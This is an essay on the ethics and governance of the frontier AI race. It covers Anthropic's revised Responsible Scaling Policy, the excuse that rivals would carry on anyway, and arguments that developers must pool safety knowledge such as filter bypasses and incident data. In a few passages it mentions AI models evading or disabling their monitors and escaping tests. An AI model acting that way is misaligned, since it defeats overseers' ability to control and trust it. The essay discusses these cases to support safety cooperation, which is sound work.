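The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

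Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the clause through the early versions of the policy. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor pushing ahead so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the much broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and many people took the promise as binding.

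In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had turned out ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which nobody can yet reliably protect a model from theft by the most capable state hackers.

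In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic describes a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

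The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The plans and the recommendations differ considerably for two of the policy's capability thresholds.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or improve them | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves will become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
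| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Log critical development work and have AI check the logs, test alignment, start ambitious security projects, publish the findings | Make a strong argument that even top-tier states and the company's own chief executive could not misuse the model, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

Anthropic expects to meet both standards in the first row. For the second row, it writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of such advanced AI.

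### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

- Anthropic may have a "highly capable" model, or be about to have one, and have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- It may have strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it is at least as safe as they are.
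- A competitor may have a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automating AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest model had met it. The first two commitments could therefore apply soon, if their conditions about competitors are also met.

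Anthropic's two commitments may well not apply in a close race against careless rivals, because the first applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead and the second only if its rivals are safe. Such a race is when a developer is most likely to say that others would carry on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the race is close. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart".

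Anthropic does say that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix leaves out. If it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its rules also require it to explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. When this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

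OpenAI and Google DeepMind put similar clauses in frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April, allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm the release, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. OpenAI's clause seems better because it requires evidence about a particular rival and sets a minimum, whereas if every developer adopted Google DeepMind's, they could all wait for one another.

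### Honesty about not stopping

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first. They feared that dropping the promise to pause would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, in a way that a published report cannot. Other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might now weaken their own promises without adding any new reporting. Anthropic would also still largely be evaluating itself.

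They changed their minds after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused when it had to, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, noting that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard and had begun to report on models it used only internally.

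Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it on similar grounds. Under the old policy, admitting that a model was dangerous could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so staff had a reason not to admit it. He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would alarm politicians. He expects them to think the company deluded, and its rivals to find it easier to raise money and hire. He accepts that a lone pause might be right in some future circumstances, but does not want to promise one.

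These are good reasons for changing the document, but they don't settle whether Anthropic may carry on. A driver who admits that he will keep speeding is more honest than one who breaks a promise to slow down, but his honesty doesn't make the speeding acceptable.

Williams and Freund also argue that a company which blames a collective action problem ought to campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since done more campaigning. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

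### "Our stopping would change nothing"

A developer that says others would carry on may mean that stopping would change nothing, or that stopping would make things worse. These claims contradict each other and need different evidence.

A developer that claims stopping would change nothing has to show that its rivals would replace it completely, by hiring its staff, buying its chips and reaching the same capabilities at about the same time, with the same total danger. Showing that they would continue is not enough. In the five-developer example, the total risk drops from 9.6% to 6.8% when one company leaves and the other four carry on.

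If a leading company stopped, its rivals seem unlikely to replace its work completely. Amodei writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so the field would presumably slow down a little if Anthropic stopped. Rivals might not all carry on at full speed, either. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026). Their statements may not lead to action, but they are some evidence against assuming that rivals are determined to race.

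Even if others would carry on anyway, that would be a poor excuse. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them both, neither would have done wrong, even though together they murdered him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

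To decide whose acts belong to the set, Parfit picks the smallest group of people who could have spared the victim if they had all acted differently. Both gunmen belong to it, but a passer-by who cheered them on does not. The rule is harder to apply when three people each stab a victim and any two wounds would kill. The victim survives if any two of them hold back, so there are three smallest groups and no reason to choose one over the others. One could repair the rule by including everyone who belongs to at least one such group.

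Parfit imagines a thousand torturers. At first, each has one victim and presses a button a thousand times. No single press makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses the button once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks the torturers still act wrongly.

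A developer has even less of an excuse than these torturers, because it is one of about half a dozen and its effect is probably large enough to notice. The torturers' position is closer to that of a customer or a junior engineer. The two gunmen are a better comparison for developers, for instance if two companies were each about to publish the same dangerous method. Kutz would hold both accountable too, since he denies that accountability depends on making a difference.

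Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, also rejects this excuse. He imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, and AI companies have not even asked the people they put at risk. He lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely reasons why companies press on, but points out that explaining behaviour does not excuse it. He thinks this reasoning and commercial incentives together lead companies to act like someone who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate.

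The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for the benefits of advanced AI. Häggström also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate when everyone judges only their own addition. If every release by every company carried a 2% risk, extinction would become more likely than not by the thirty-fifth release.

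The same reply applies to a single wrongdoer who is easy to replace. A firm offers a lorry driver money to tip drums of solvent into a river, and he knows that another driver will do it that evening if he refuses. The fish will die either way, but if he tips the drums, he has poisoned the river, and people downstream can demand that he help clean it up. If being replaceable excused him, it would also excuse every other driver the firm might have called.

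This reply assumes that the act is wrong to begin with. Tipping solvent into a river is clearly wrong, but training a model with proper precautions may not be. Developers therefore cannot excuse carelessness by saying that others would carry on anyway, though they may not need an excuse if they take proper precautions.

### "Our stopping would make things worse"

Parfit's gunmen cannot say that they fired to prevent something worse, but some developers can. The philosopher Bernard Williams discusses a similar case, in which George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who will do the work with more enthusiasm. Williams doubts that George ought to take the job just because the results would be better, since he thinks each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. Many people would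 tell George to take it.

But George helps only if he works more slowly than the other man would. A careful company at the front of the race is more like a George who becomes the laboratory's most productive chemist. To show that the world is better off with it in the race, it has to point to some other benefit that outweighs the pressure it puts on its rivals.

The five-developer example suggests how large the benefit must be. Suppose one company is more careful than the rest and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 2%. The total risk is then 8.7%. If it leaves and the others hurry less, each of their risks drops to 1.75% and the total to 6.8%. Its departure would increase the total risk only if each rival's risk instead rose above about 2.25%. So for its presence to reduce the total, it must lower each rival's risk by at least a quarter of a percentage point overall. Since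 its competitive pressure adds a quarter of a point, its good influence has to remove about half a point. Having safe models of its own is not enough, because even if they were perfectly safe, the total would be 7.8% with the company in the race and 6.8% without it, unless its presence also made the others safer.

Anthropic has some evidence that one developer's safety practices influence others. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies introduced filters like its own against biological weapons. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in those practices.

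But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some of them arguing that it has pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI. Anthropic's influence can also lower standards, as Williams and Freund feared when it dropped its promise to pause. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. Häggström thinks developers should have to prove that their models are safe enough, because they expose everyone else to the danger. For the same reason, a developer should have to prove any claim that the world is safer with it in the race.

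The claim also excuses less than developers sometimes suggest. A company might lose its influence if it stopped for good, but not necessarily if it delayed briefly. When Anthropic announced its six-week training delay in November, its shares rose by about 7%, according to Nolan, though other news may have helped. Amodei is proposing that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. If a longer wait would let careless rivals overtake Anthropic, that could excuse it for not waiting the other 46 to 76 days, but it would not excuse a company that refused to wait at all.

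### From an excuse to a reason to help

Anthropic's argument for not pausing alone assumes that the total risk depends on several developers. If so, most of the risk a developer worries about comes from other companies' models, and the developer may do more good by reducing that risk than by reducing the risk from its own models.

In the original example, if one of the five companies halves its own risk, the total falls from 9.6% to 8.7%. If it instead finds a less effective precaution, which cuts a company's risk by half a percentage point, and shares it with the other four, the total falls to 7.3%, an improvement two and a half times as large. As the number of rivals grows, a company achieves less by stopping alone and can achieve more by sharing precautions.

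A developer that argues others would carry on anyway has another reason to share in joint action. It is asking the public to tolerate the danger from its models on the grounds that only joint action can deal with the problem. If it then refuses to take part when doing so would be only a small burden, it undermines its own defence.

Being replaceable may also weaken a company's reason to help. A company that knows about the leaky filter might say that its rivals will soon find the hole. A warning achieves little if they would find it tomorrow, but removes two months of danger if they would need that long. The company should apply the same standard of evidence to this claim as it does when deciding whether to stop, and it will seldom know that a rival is about to find the hole.

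Sharing can also bring conditional promises into effect. Under its appendix, Anthropic must try to match a better safeguard once it has strong evidence that a competitor uses one and that the cost would be similar. It can hardly get that evidence unless the competitor explains the safeguard. If every developer had made the same promise, one company could raise the standard for all of them by publishing how its safeguard works. Amodei (2026) similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had happened to it, which a company can do properly only if it knows what went wrong.

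### When a developer thinks its lead is a safeguard

Some developers may reply that the best protection is for the most careful company to stay ahead, because it would have time to study dangerous capabilities before anyone else had them, and more influence over the rest. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull the others upward "with more force", though he adds that a company that is behind can still do this to some extent.

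On this view, helping rivals has a hidden drawback. If a rival has finished a model but is holding it back because of the leaky filter, telling the rival how to fix the filter lets it release the model sooner. Some safety methods help competitors even more directly. For example, alignment research can make a model better at following instructions, which customers will pay for.

A developer that values its lead has a reason to withhold findings that would make a rival much faster and only a little safer. But a warning about the filter gives the rival little help in building a more capable model, so the developer still has a reason to share it, even if the lead really is a safeguard.

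A short lead also offers limited protection, because it gives the leader time to be careful but does not stop a company three months behind from causing a disaster. The leader might prevent one by using its more advanced AI for defence, but a few months may be too little time to build those defences and persuade everyone to use them. The smaller the lead, the more the leader's safety plan depends on the companies behind it.

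The lead protects people only if the leader is also willing to give it up. Anthropic promises to do so in the first commitment of its appendix, and its six-week delay is a modest example. A company prepared to lose six weeks for its own security can hardly object to losing a few days to warn a rival about a serious danger.

Outsiders should be wary of the argument because so many companies could make it. Häggström recounts that DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and then xAI began out of distrust of OpenAI. At most one company can have the lead that keeps everyone safe, and each is judging its own claim to it. A fair test is whether a company shares the findings that would make its rivals safer without making them much faster. A company that withholds even those findings is putting its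 lead ahead of the safety that the lead was supposed to provide.

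## Does joint responsibility require pooling safety knowledge?

If OpenAI accepted that its haste makes Google's models more dangerous, it could slow down or pay into a fund for victims without sharing its safety findings. So the claim that joint responsibility requires developers to pool their safety knowledge needs a further argument.

In November 2025, OpenAI recommended pooling safety knowledge without calling it a duty. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) proposed that frontier labs agree to share safety research, "learnings about new risks" and ways to make the race less intense. The company compared this to the building codes and fire standards that have saved many lives. It did not explain which findings a lab could keep private, or what a lab should do if the others never agreed.

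There are at least four ways to argue from joint responsibility to a duty to share safety knowledge. They start from the duty to organise, an obligation of the whole group, complicity, and what each developer adds to the danger.

### Deciding together without the facts

Held thought that people facing a danger may have to organise themselves so that they can decide what to do. Her view leads to pooling with one more premise:

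1. The developers ought to set up a way of deciding together how to deal with the danger.
2. A group cannot decide well if its members hide facts that bear on the decision.
3. So each developer ought to disclose the safety knowledge that the decision requires.

In Held's example of the injured man, suppose one rescuer notices that the man's neck may be broken but keeps quiet. The others vote to carry him to the road, and moving him paralyses him. The rescuers did organise, but the others voted without knowing the most important fact about his injury. Developers would have a similar problem if they tried to agree on a limit based on how well models evade monitoring, while each kept secret how often its own models had done so.

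The argument for pooling safety knowledge covers only knowledge that bears on a joint decision. Each company can repair its own filter without a joint decision, so the argument may not cover a trick that gets past that filter. The argument also doesn't show that rivals must see the information, because the developers could give it to an outside panel and let the panel decide.

However, an undisclosed finding can matter before any group exists. Passengers who do not know that the attacker has a knife may not see why they need to organise. Similarly, if only one developer has seen a model disable its monitors, that developer may have to tell the others before they can see the need for a limit.

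### A part for each developer

Aas and Wringe think that even a loosely connected group can have an obligation. If they are right, one can argue as follows:

1. The developers as a group ought to reduce the danger.
2. When a group ought to do something, each member ought to do the part that a sensible plan would give it, provided that enough others will do theirs.
3. Any sensible plan would have a developer that finds a flaw tell the others who share it.
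4. So each developer ought to pool what it finds.

The third premise is hard to deny, because companies that test separately find different weaknesses. Suppose there are 100 ways to get past a common type of filter, and each of five companies finds 20 of them at random. A company working alone can close 20 holes. If all five pool their results, they will know about 67 holes on average (100 × (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>)), and each can close all of them. An attacker needs only one hole, so the filter still isn't safe, but finding one of the remaining 33 is harder than finding one of 80.

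The first premise is the weak one, since Collins and King doubt that a group with no way of making decisions has obligations at all. The condition that others do their part is less of a problem for sharing safety knowledge than for slowing down. A developer that slows down alone may achieve little, but a warning about the filter protects people from misuse of a rival's model even if the rival shares nothing in return.

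### Making up for lost tests

Complicity supports a third argument:

1. Anyone complicit in a wrong ought to help prevent the harm that may result, or repair it.
2. Developers that race carelessly are complicit in the risks their rivals take.
3. Sharing safety knowledge helps to prevent that harm.
4. So those developers ought to share it.

On the most plausible account of complicity, the second premise is true only of developers whose pace or methods foreseeably make a rival less safe. The conclusion also doesn't quite follow, because slowing down would help prevent the harm too, and a developer might prefer that.

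One reply is that sharing sometimes makes up for the wrong more directly than slowing down does. In the earlier example, OpenAI's haste led Google to cut its tests. If OpenAI now slows down, Google may test its next model properly, but the model it has already released still has any faults that the skipped tests would have revealed. OpenAI can help with those faults by telling Google what its own tests found in similar models.

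### Contribution without a group

A developer could reject every theory of group agency and complicity and still accept this argument:

1. Anyone who foreseeably adds to a danger to other people ought to remove or offset what they add, even at a cost that a bystander would not have to bear.
2. Each developer's pace adds to the danger from its rivals' models.
3. Sharing safety knowledge can offset this.
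4. So a developer that does not slow down enough to remove its contribution ought to share.

Imagine several quarries blasting near a mountain road. One owner notices cracks in the rock above the road, which her blasts or a neighbour's may have caused. She ought to tell the road crew and probably pay for a survey of the rest of the slope. A hiker who sees the same cracks should report them too, but nobody would expect the hiker to pay for a survey.

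In the five-developer example, each company's pace adds a quarter of a percentage point to each rival's risk. A shared precaution that cut each rival's risk by the same amount would cancel this out. If a company then found a second precaution, only beneficence would require sharing it.

Offsetting is not always acceptable. A driver cannot make up for speeding by filling in potholes on another road. It seems more acceptable for developers, because the pressure and the precaution both affect the chance that a rival's model will hurt people.

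This argument justifies a smaller duty than the others might, but its premises are the easiest to accept. Even a defender of the separate-responsibility view could agree with it if they count the effect of a developer's pace on its rivals as part of the developer's own conduct.

### How the arguments compare with beneficence

A special obligation can differ from beneficence in who owes it, how much sacrifice it requires, how much choice it leaves, and what someone owes after breaching it.

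| Reason to share | Who owes it | Sacrifice | Choice | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General beneficence | Anyone with useful knowledge | Modest | Wide, except in an emergency | Usually no repair |
| Duty to organise | Anyone whose help the joint decision needs | What a workable decision requires | May use a go-between, but may not hide relevant facts | An explanation to the others |
| Part in a group obligation | Each member of the group | A fair share, if enough others do theirs | Little, if a sensible plan settles the member's part | An explanation, and making up the missed part |
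| Complicity | Those who took part in the wrong | Large, and more for a leading role | Any means that would prevent or repair the harm | Apology and repair to victims |
| Contribution | Those who added to the danger | Enough to offset what they added | May slow down instead, if that works | Repair in proportion to the contribution |

The duty to organise adds least to identifying who is obliged, since it could bind a chip maker as well as a developer. It adds more by limiting how members of the group can contribute, because they cannot withhold an inconvenient fact and donate to academic research instead.

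Complicity would make the greatest difference after a disaster, but only for a developer that was complicit. Contribution has similar but smaller effects. It also lets a developer slow down instead of sharing safety knowledge, unless slowing down would not help, such as when a rival is already using a filter with a hole in it.

### Which findings developers would have to share

Knowledge of a newly found hazard, such as a trick that beats a safety filter, is the easiest kind to share. Telling a rival usually takes little time, and the finding has little commercial value. Beneficence will often be enough to require a warning, and the other arguments mostly make it harder for a developer to justify refusing when warning is burdensome.

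Incident data are harder to share, because they embarrass a company and may help people to sue it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, an admission any future plaintiff can quote. But a company may not be able to interpret its own incidents without knowing about other companies' incidents. Although one model's escape from a test may look like bad luck, when models from four companies escape from tests run by the same contractor, the test environment is the obvious place to look for the cause.

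The duty to organise applies most clearly to incident data, because developers cannot choose a sensible limit without knowing how often things go wrong. They need to know what the model did, which safeguards failed and which warnings staff missed, but rarely a customer's name or how the company trained the model.

A company can let others benefit from a safety test without giving them the test. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models to look for problems the other company had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). One advantage over publishing the tests is that a developer that knows the questions in advance may train its model to pass them without making it safer. But testing a public model comes too late to stop its release. A sensible joint plan would probably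 include tests of unreleased models, with each company running the tests it does best.

Protective techniques that are expensive to develop are the hardest to share. Suppose a company spends $80 million developing a better way to monitor its models. Beneficence would not normally require the company to give the method away, and a strict requirement to share it might discourage such research.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate:

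- They trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates loses little if the others do not.
- A company gains little by taking advantage of the others' cooperation.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Warning rivals about a filter fits the third condition well, but giving away an $80 million technique does not. As a compromise, the developer could let rivals use the technique if they pay part of its cost. If four rivals adopted it and the cost were split equally, each of the five companies would pay $16 million. A developer that had pushed a poorer rival into cutting corners might have to accept a smaller payment, because the people at risk from that rival's model have no control over what the rival can afford.

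### Warning rivals about the filter

The company whose filter can be bypassed should give its rivals the wording that beats it, or enough examples to reproduce the problem. If the repair is simple, the company should explain the repair too. But it can withhold the software its testers used to find the trick, because that software might help an attacker find others.

A developer that finds a way past its safety filter also has to decide when to tell rivals that use the same filter. If its repair will take a week and a rival leaks the trick before then, attackers could use it against the developer's model. But if it waits until the repair is done, those rivals are exposed for an extra week. It should probably tell their security staff in confidence straight away, and tell the public only once the rivals have had time to fix the hole.

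The Frontier Model Forum is a convenient channel for warnings, but it doesn't reach every developer. SpaceX's AI division, for example, was not a member in June 2026. A company that distrusts a rival could pass a warning through a government agency or a contractor that works for both companies.

So far the company has used only some staff time, and beneficence would probably require all of this. Joint responsibility matters more if the warning requires a larger sacrifice. Suppose that explaining why the trick works would reveal a training method and save each rival two months of research. Beneficence might then allow the company to send the examples without the explanation, even if the rivals would take longer to repair their filters.

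The company could have a duty to give the full explanation if it had contributed to the problem, for example by launching a product so early that its rivals installed the filter without testing it. The duty would be clearer still if the company had published the filter's design and encouraged others to use it. It would then be like a carmaker that discovers a fault in brakes it has already sold, and would have to warn everyone who used the design, even at considerable cost.

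If the company says nothing and an attacker later uses the trick on a rival's model, what the company owes the victims depends on whether it helped cause the rival to rush. Even if it did, the rival would normally owe them more, because it chose to release its model without properly testing the filter.

### A warning without the method

Developers can sometimes warn people about a danger without revealing how to exploit it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 5 December 2026. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), researchers at the two companies were testing unreleased models when they separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

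The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They then told the public that the weaknesses existed but were not an immediate threat. They urged people to move to newer, post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies will move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

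Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. This suggests a reasonable rule for developers, which is to publish a finding in full when nobody can do harm with it, and otherwise to tell people what they need to know to protect themselves.

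The December warning could leave out the methods because a replacement was ready, and a bank can adopt the new standards without knowing how to break the old ones. A rival AI developer with a filter that can be bypassed may have no replacement, so it needs to know the bypass method to test a repair.

Warnings without details can also cause alarm. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the companies made their announcement.

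The announcement shows that two rivals can coordinate a warning, but it is weaker evidence that they pooled what they knew. The companies did not say whether they had shown each other their methods. They may have had good reason not to share them, since each extra person who knows how to break a widely used code makes a leak more likely. Responsibility based on contribution or complicity would not require a developer to share a method if sharing it increased the danger.

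### Safety knowledge that makes models more capable

One objection to pooling is that some safety knowledge also helps a rival build a more powerful model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs, so that developers give up less by choosing them. It adds that some design choices might improve both safety and performance. Sharing such a choice would make a rival's model safer but might also speed up the rival's progress.

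The size of the conflict varies. The model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a number, *θ*, to measure how much safety a developer loses as it raises performance. If *θ* is 0.5, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about 0.5%, unless the developer spends more on safety. A high *θ* means a large "safety tax", the performance a developer gives up to build a safe system. If *θ* is zero or negative, there is no safety tax.

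The objection is weak against sharing information about hazards and incidents, from which a rival mostly learns what is wrong with its own models. It is stronger against sharing protective techniques.

Instead of withholding such a technique, a developer could share it in exchange for something. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the leader of a technology race helps a trailing rival by sharing some discoveries, and the rival agrees in return not to pursue one risky technology. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side does better by keeping it. But their model is about competing states, and companies that made a similar bargain might violate competition law.

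### When safer technology leads to more risk

Another objection is that developers may take more risk when safety becomes easier to achieve. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model of this by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors. In the model, companies choose how much safety to give up for performance. A riskier system is more capable, so it brings a larger reward if it does not cause a disaster.

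Suppose everyone learns of a technique that makes systems safer at every level of performance. A company could keep its present performance and enjoy the lower risk, or build a more capable system and accept some of the old risk again. Competition pushes it towards the second choice.

For example, a new technique might cut the chance that a company's model causes a disaster from 2% to 1%. If the company then gives the model more dangerous work and the chance rises to 1.6%, the technique has achieved less than half of the reduction it could have. If the chance goes back to 2%, the technique has not made anyone safer.

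How much of the benefit survives depends on the companies' position:

- Some companies already operate at such a high level of performance that going further would be too expensive. They have no room to take more risk, so in the model any safety improvement reduces the danger.
- Somewhat careful companies have more room. A small improvement may encourage them to be more reckless, and only the largest improvements are sure to help.
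- The total danger can rise above its original level, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also raises the highest performance companies can reach. If it does, even companies in the first situation would lose some of the benefit.

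The objection applies to new techniques much more than to warnings. A rival with a flawed filter decided what to release while believing that the filter worked. Learning about the flaw shows the rival that it has been taking more risk than it intended, which gives it a reason to hold back until it fixes the flaw. Incident data can have the same effect.

The model gives some reason to combine pooling of safety techniques with a common limit on development. A company at the limit cannot trade a safety improvement for more performance. Pooling and a limit might therefore each do more good if the other is also in place.

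*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a forum post about the probability of an AI catastrophe ("p(doom)"), raises a different worry. Reckless labs may ignore even convincing safety research because acting on it would cost them money, while cautious labs act on it and lose business. This is a reason to make safety techniques cheap to adopt, but not much of a reason to keep them secret, since reckless labs won't adopt techniques they don't know about.

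### Does competition law get in the way?

A developer might also say that the law forbids it to cooperate with rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines this excuse under American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

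Felstead thinks an agreement to pause development could fall into the first group, because the companies would be agreeing to produce less. He is much less worried about companies that share incident reports or test each other's models. If anyone challenged these practices, courts would probably uphold most of them under the rule of reason.

The risk grows if a company shares commercial secrets along with safety knowledge. The company with the leaky filter can describe the trick without mentioning when it will release its next model or what it will charge, and it doesn't need its rivals to promise anything in return.

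Felstead mainly worries that uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating even where the law would allow it. The International Center for Law & Economics cites his suggestion that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. In December 2024, the government had withdrawn its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to Amato's *FTC and DOJ request public comments*.

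Felstead discusses several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could protect exchanges of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- Companies could register a joint research project under an existing law. Courts would then apply the rule of reason, and a company that lost a case would pay only the actual damages, instead of three times as much.
- Companies could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department can answer yes or no, or decline to say.

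Most of the public argument in late 2026 has been about slowing AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued in September over an alleged slowdown agreement, basing their case on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require a competition-law waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

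The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts whether companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, though many would welcome official guidance. One expert pointed to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety.

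These critics have a point about agreements to slow down, which could protect the largest companies from competition. But a warning about a leaky filter leaves every company free to compete and may help a smaller one stay in business. Competition law is therefore a fairly good excuse for not signing an agreement to pause, but a poor one for keeping quiet about a hazard.

The law is less clear about tests of unreleased models, which might reveal a rival's plans. A developer worried about this can ask the Justice Department before refusing to take part. No developer had done so when Felstead wrote in 2025. He thought they might fear that the department would decline to answer and leave them more uncertain than before. The worry is understandable, but a developer with a special obligation to share would have to accept some legal risk, or at least ask for permission.

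## Who belongs to the responsible group, and how much does each owe?

A developer that accepts a duty to share its findings, along with some legal risk, will want to know who else has the same duty. OpenAI and Google would belong to any group responsible for the race. It is less clear whether the group includes a company six months behind them, the firm that makes their chips, a fund that invests in them, a government that urges them on, or an engineer who works for one of them.

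### Where the group ends

There are three plausible tests of membership:

- Contribution: an agent belongs if its conduct foreseeably adds to the danger from the race.
- Participation: it belongs if it has a place in the race, as a competitor or as part of one.
- Capacity: it belongs if it could make the danger noticeably smaller at a cost it can bear.

The tests agree about the leading developers, but not about most other agents.

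| Agent | Contribution | Participation | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer some months behind | If others hurry because of it | Yes | Mostly over its own models |
| Chip maker | Yes, indirectly | Only as a supplier | Yes |
| Large investor | Yes, indirectly | Only as a backer | Some |
| Government that urges speed | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, probably the most |
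| Individual researcher | Very little | Yes | Little, except by speaking up |
| University laboratory that finds the hole in the filter | No | No | Yes, for that hole |

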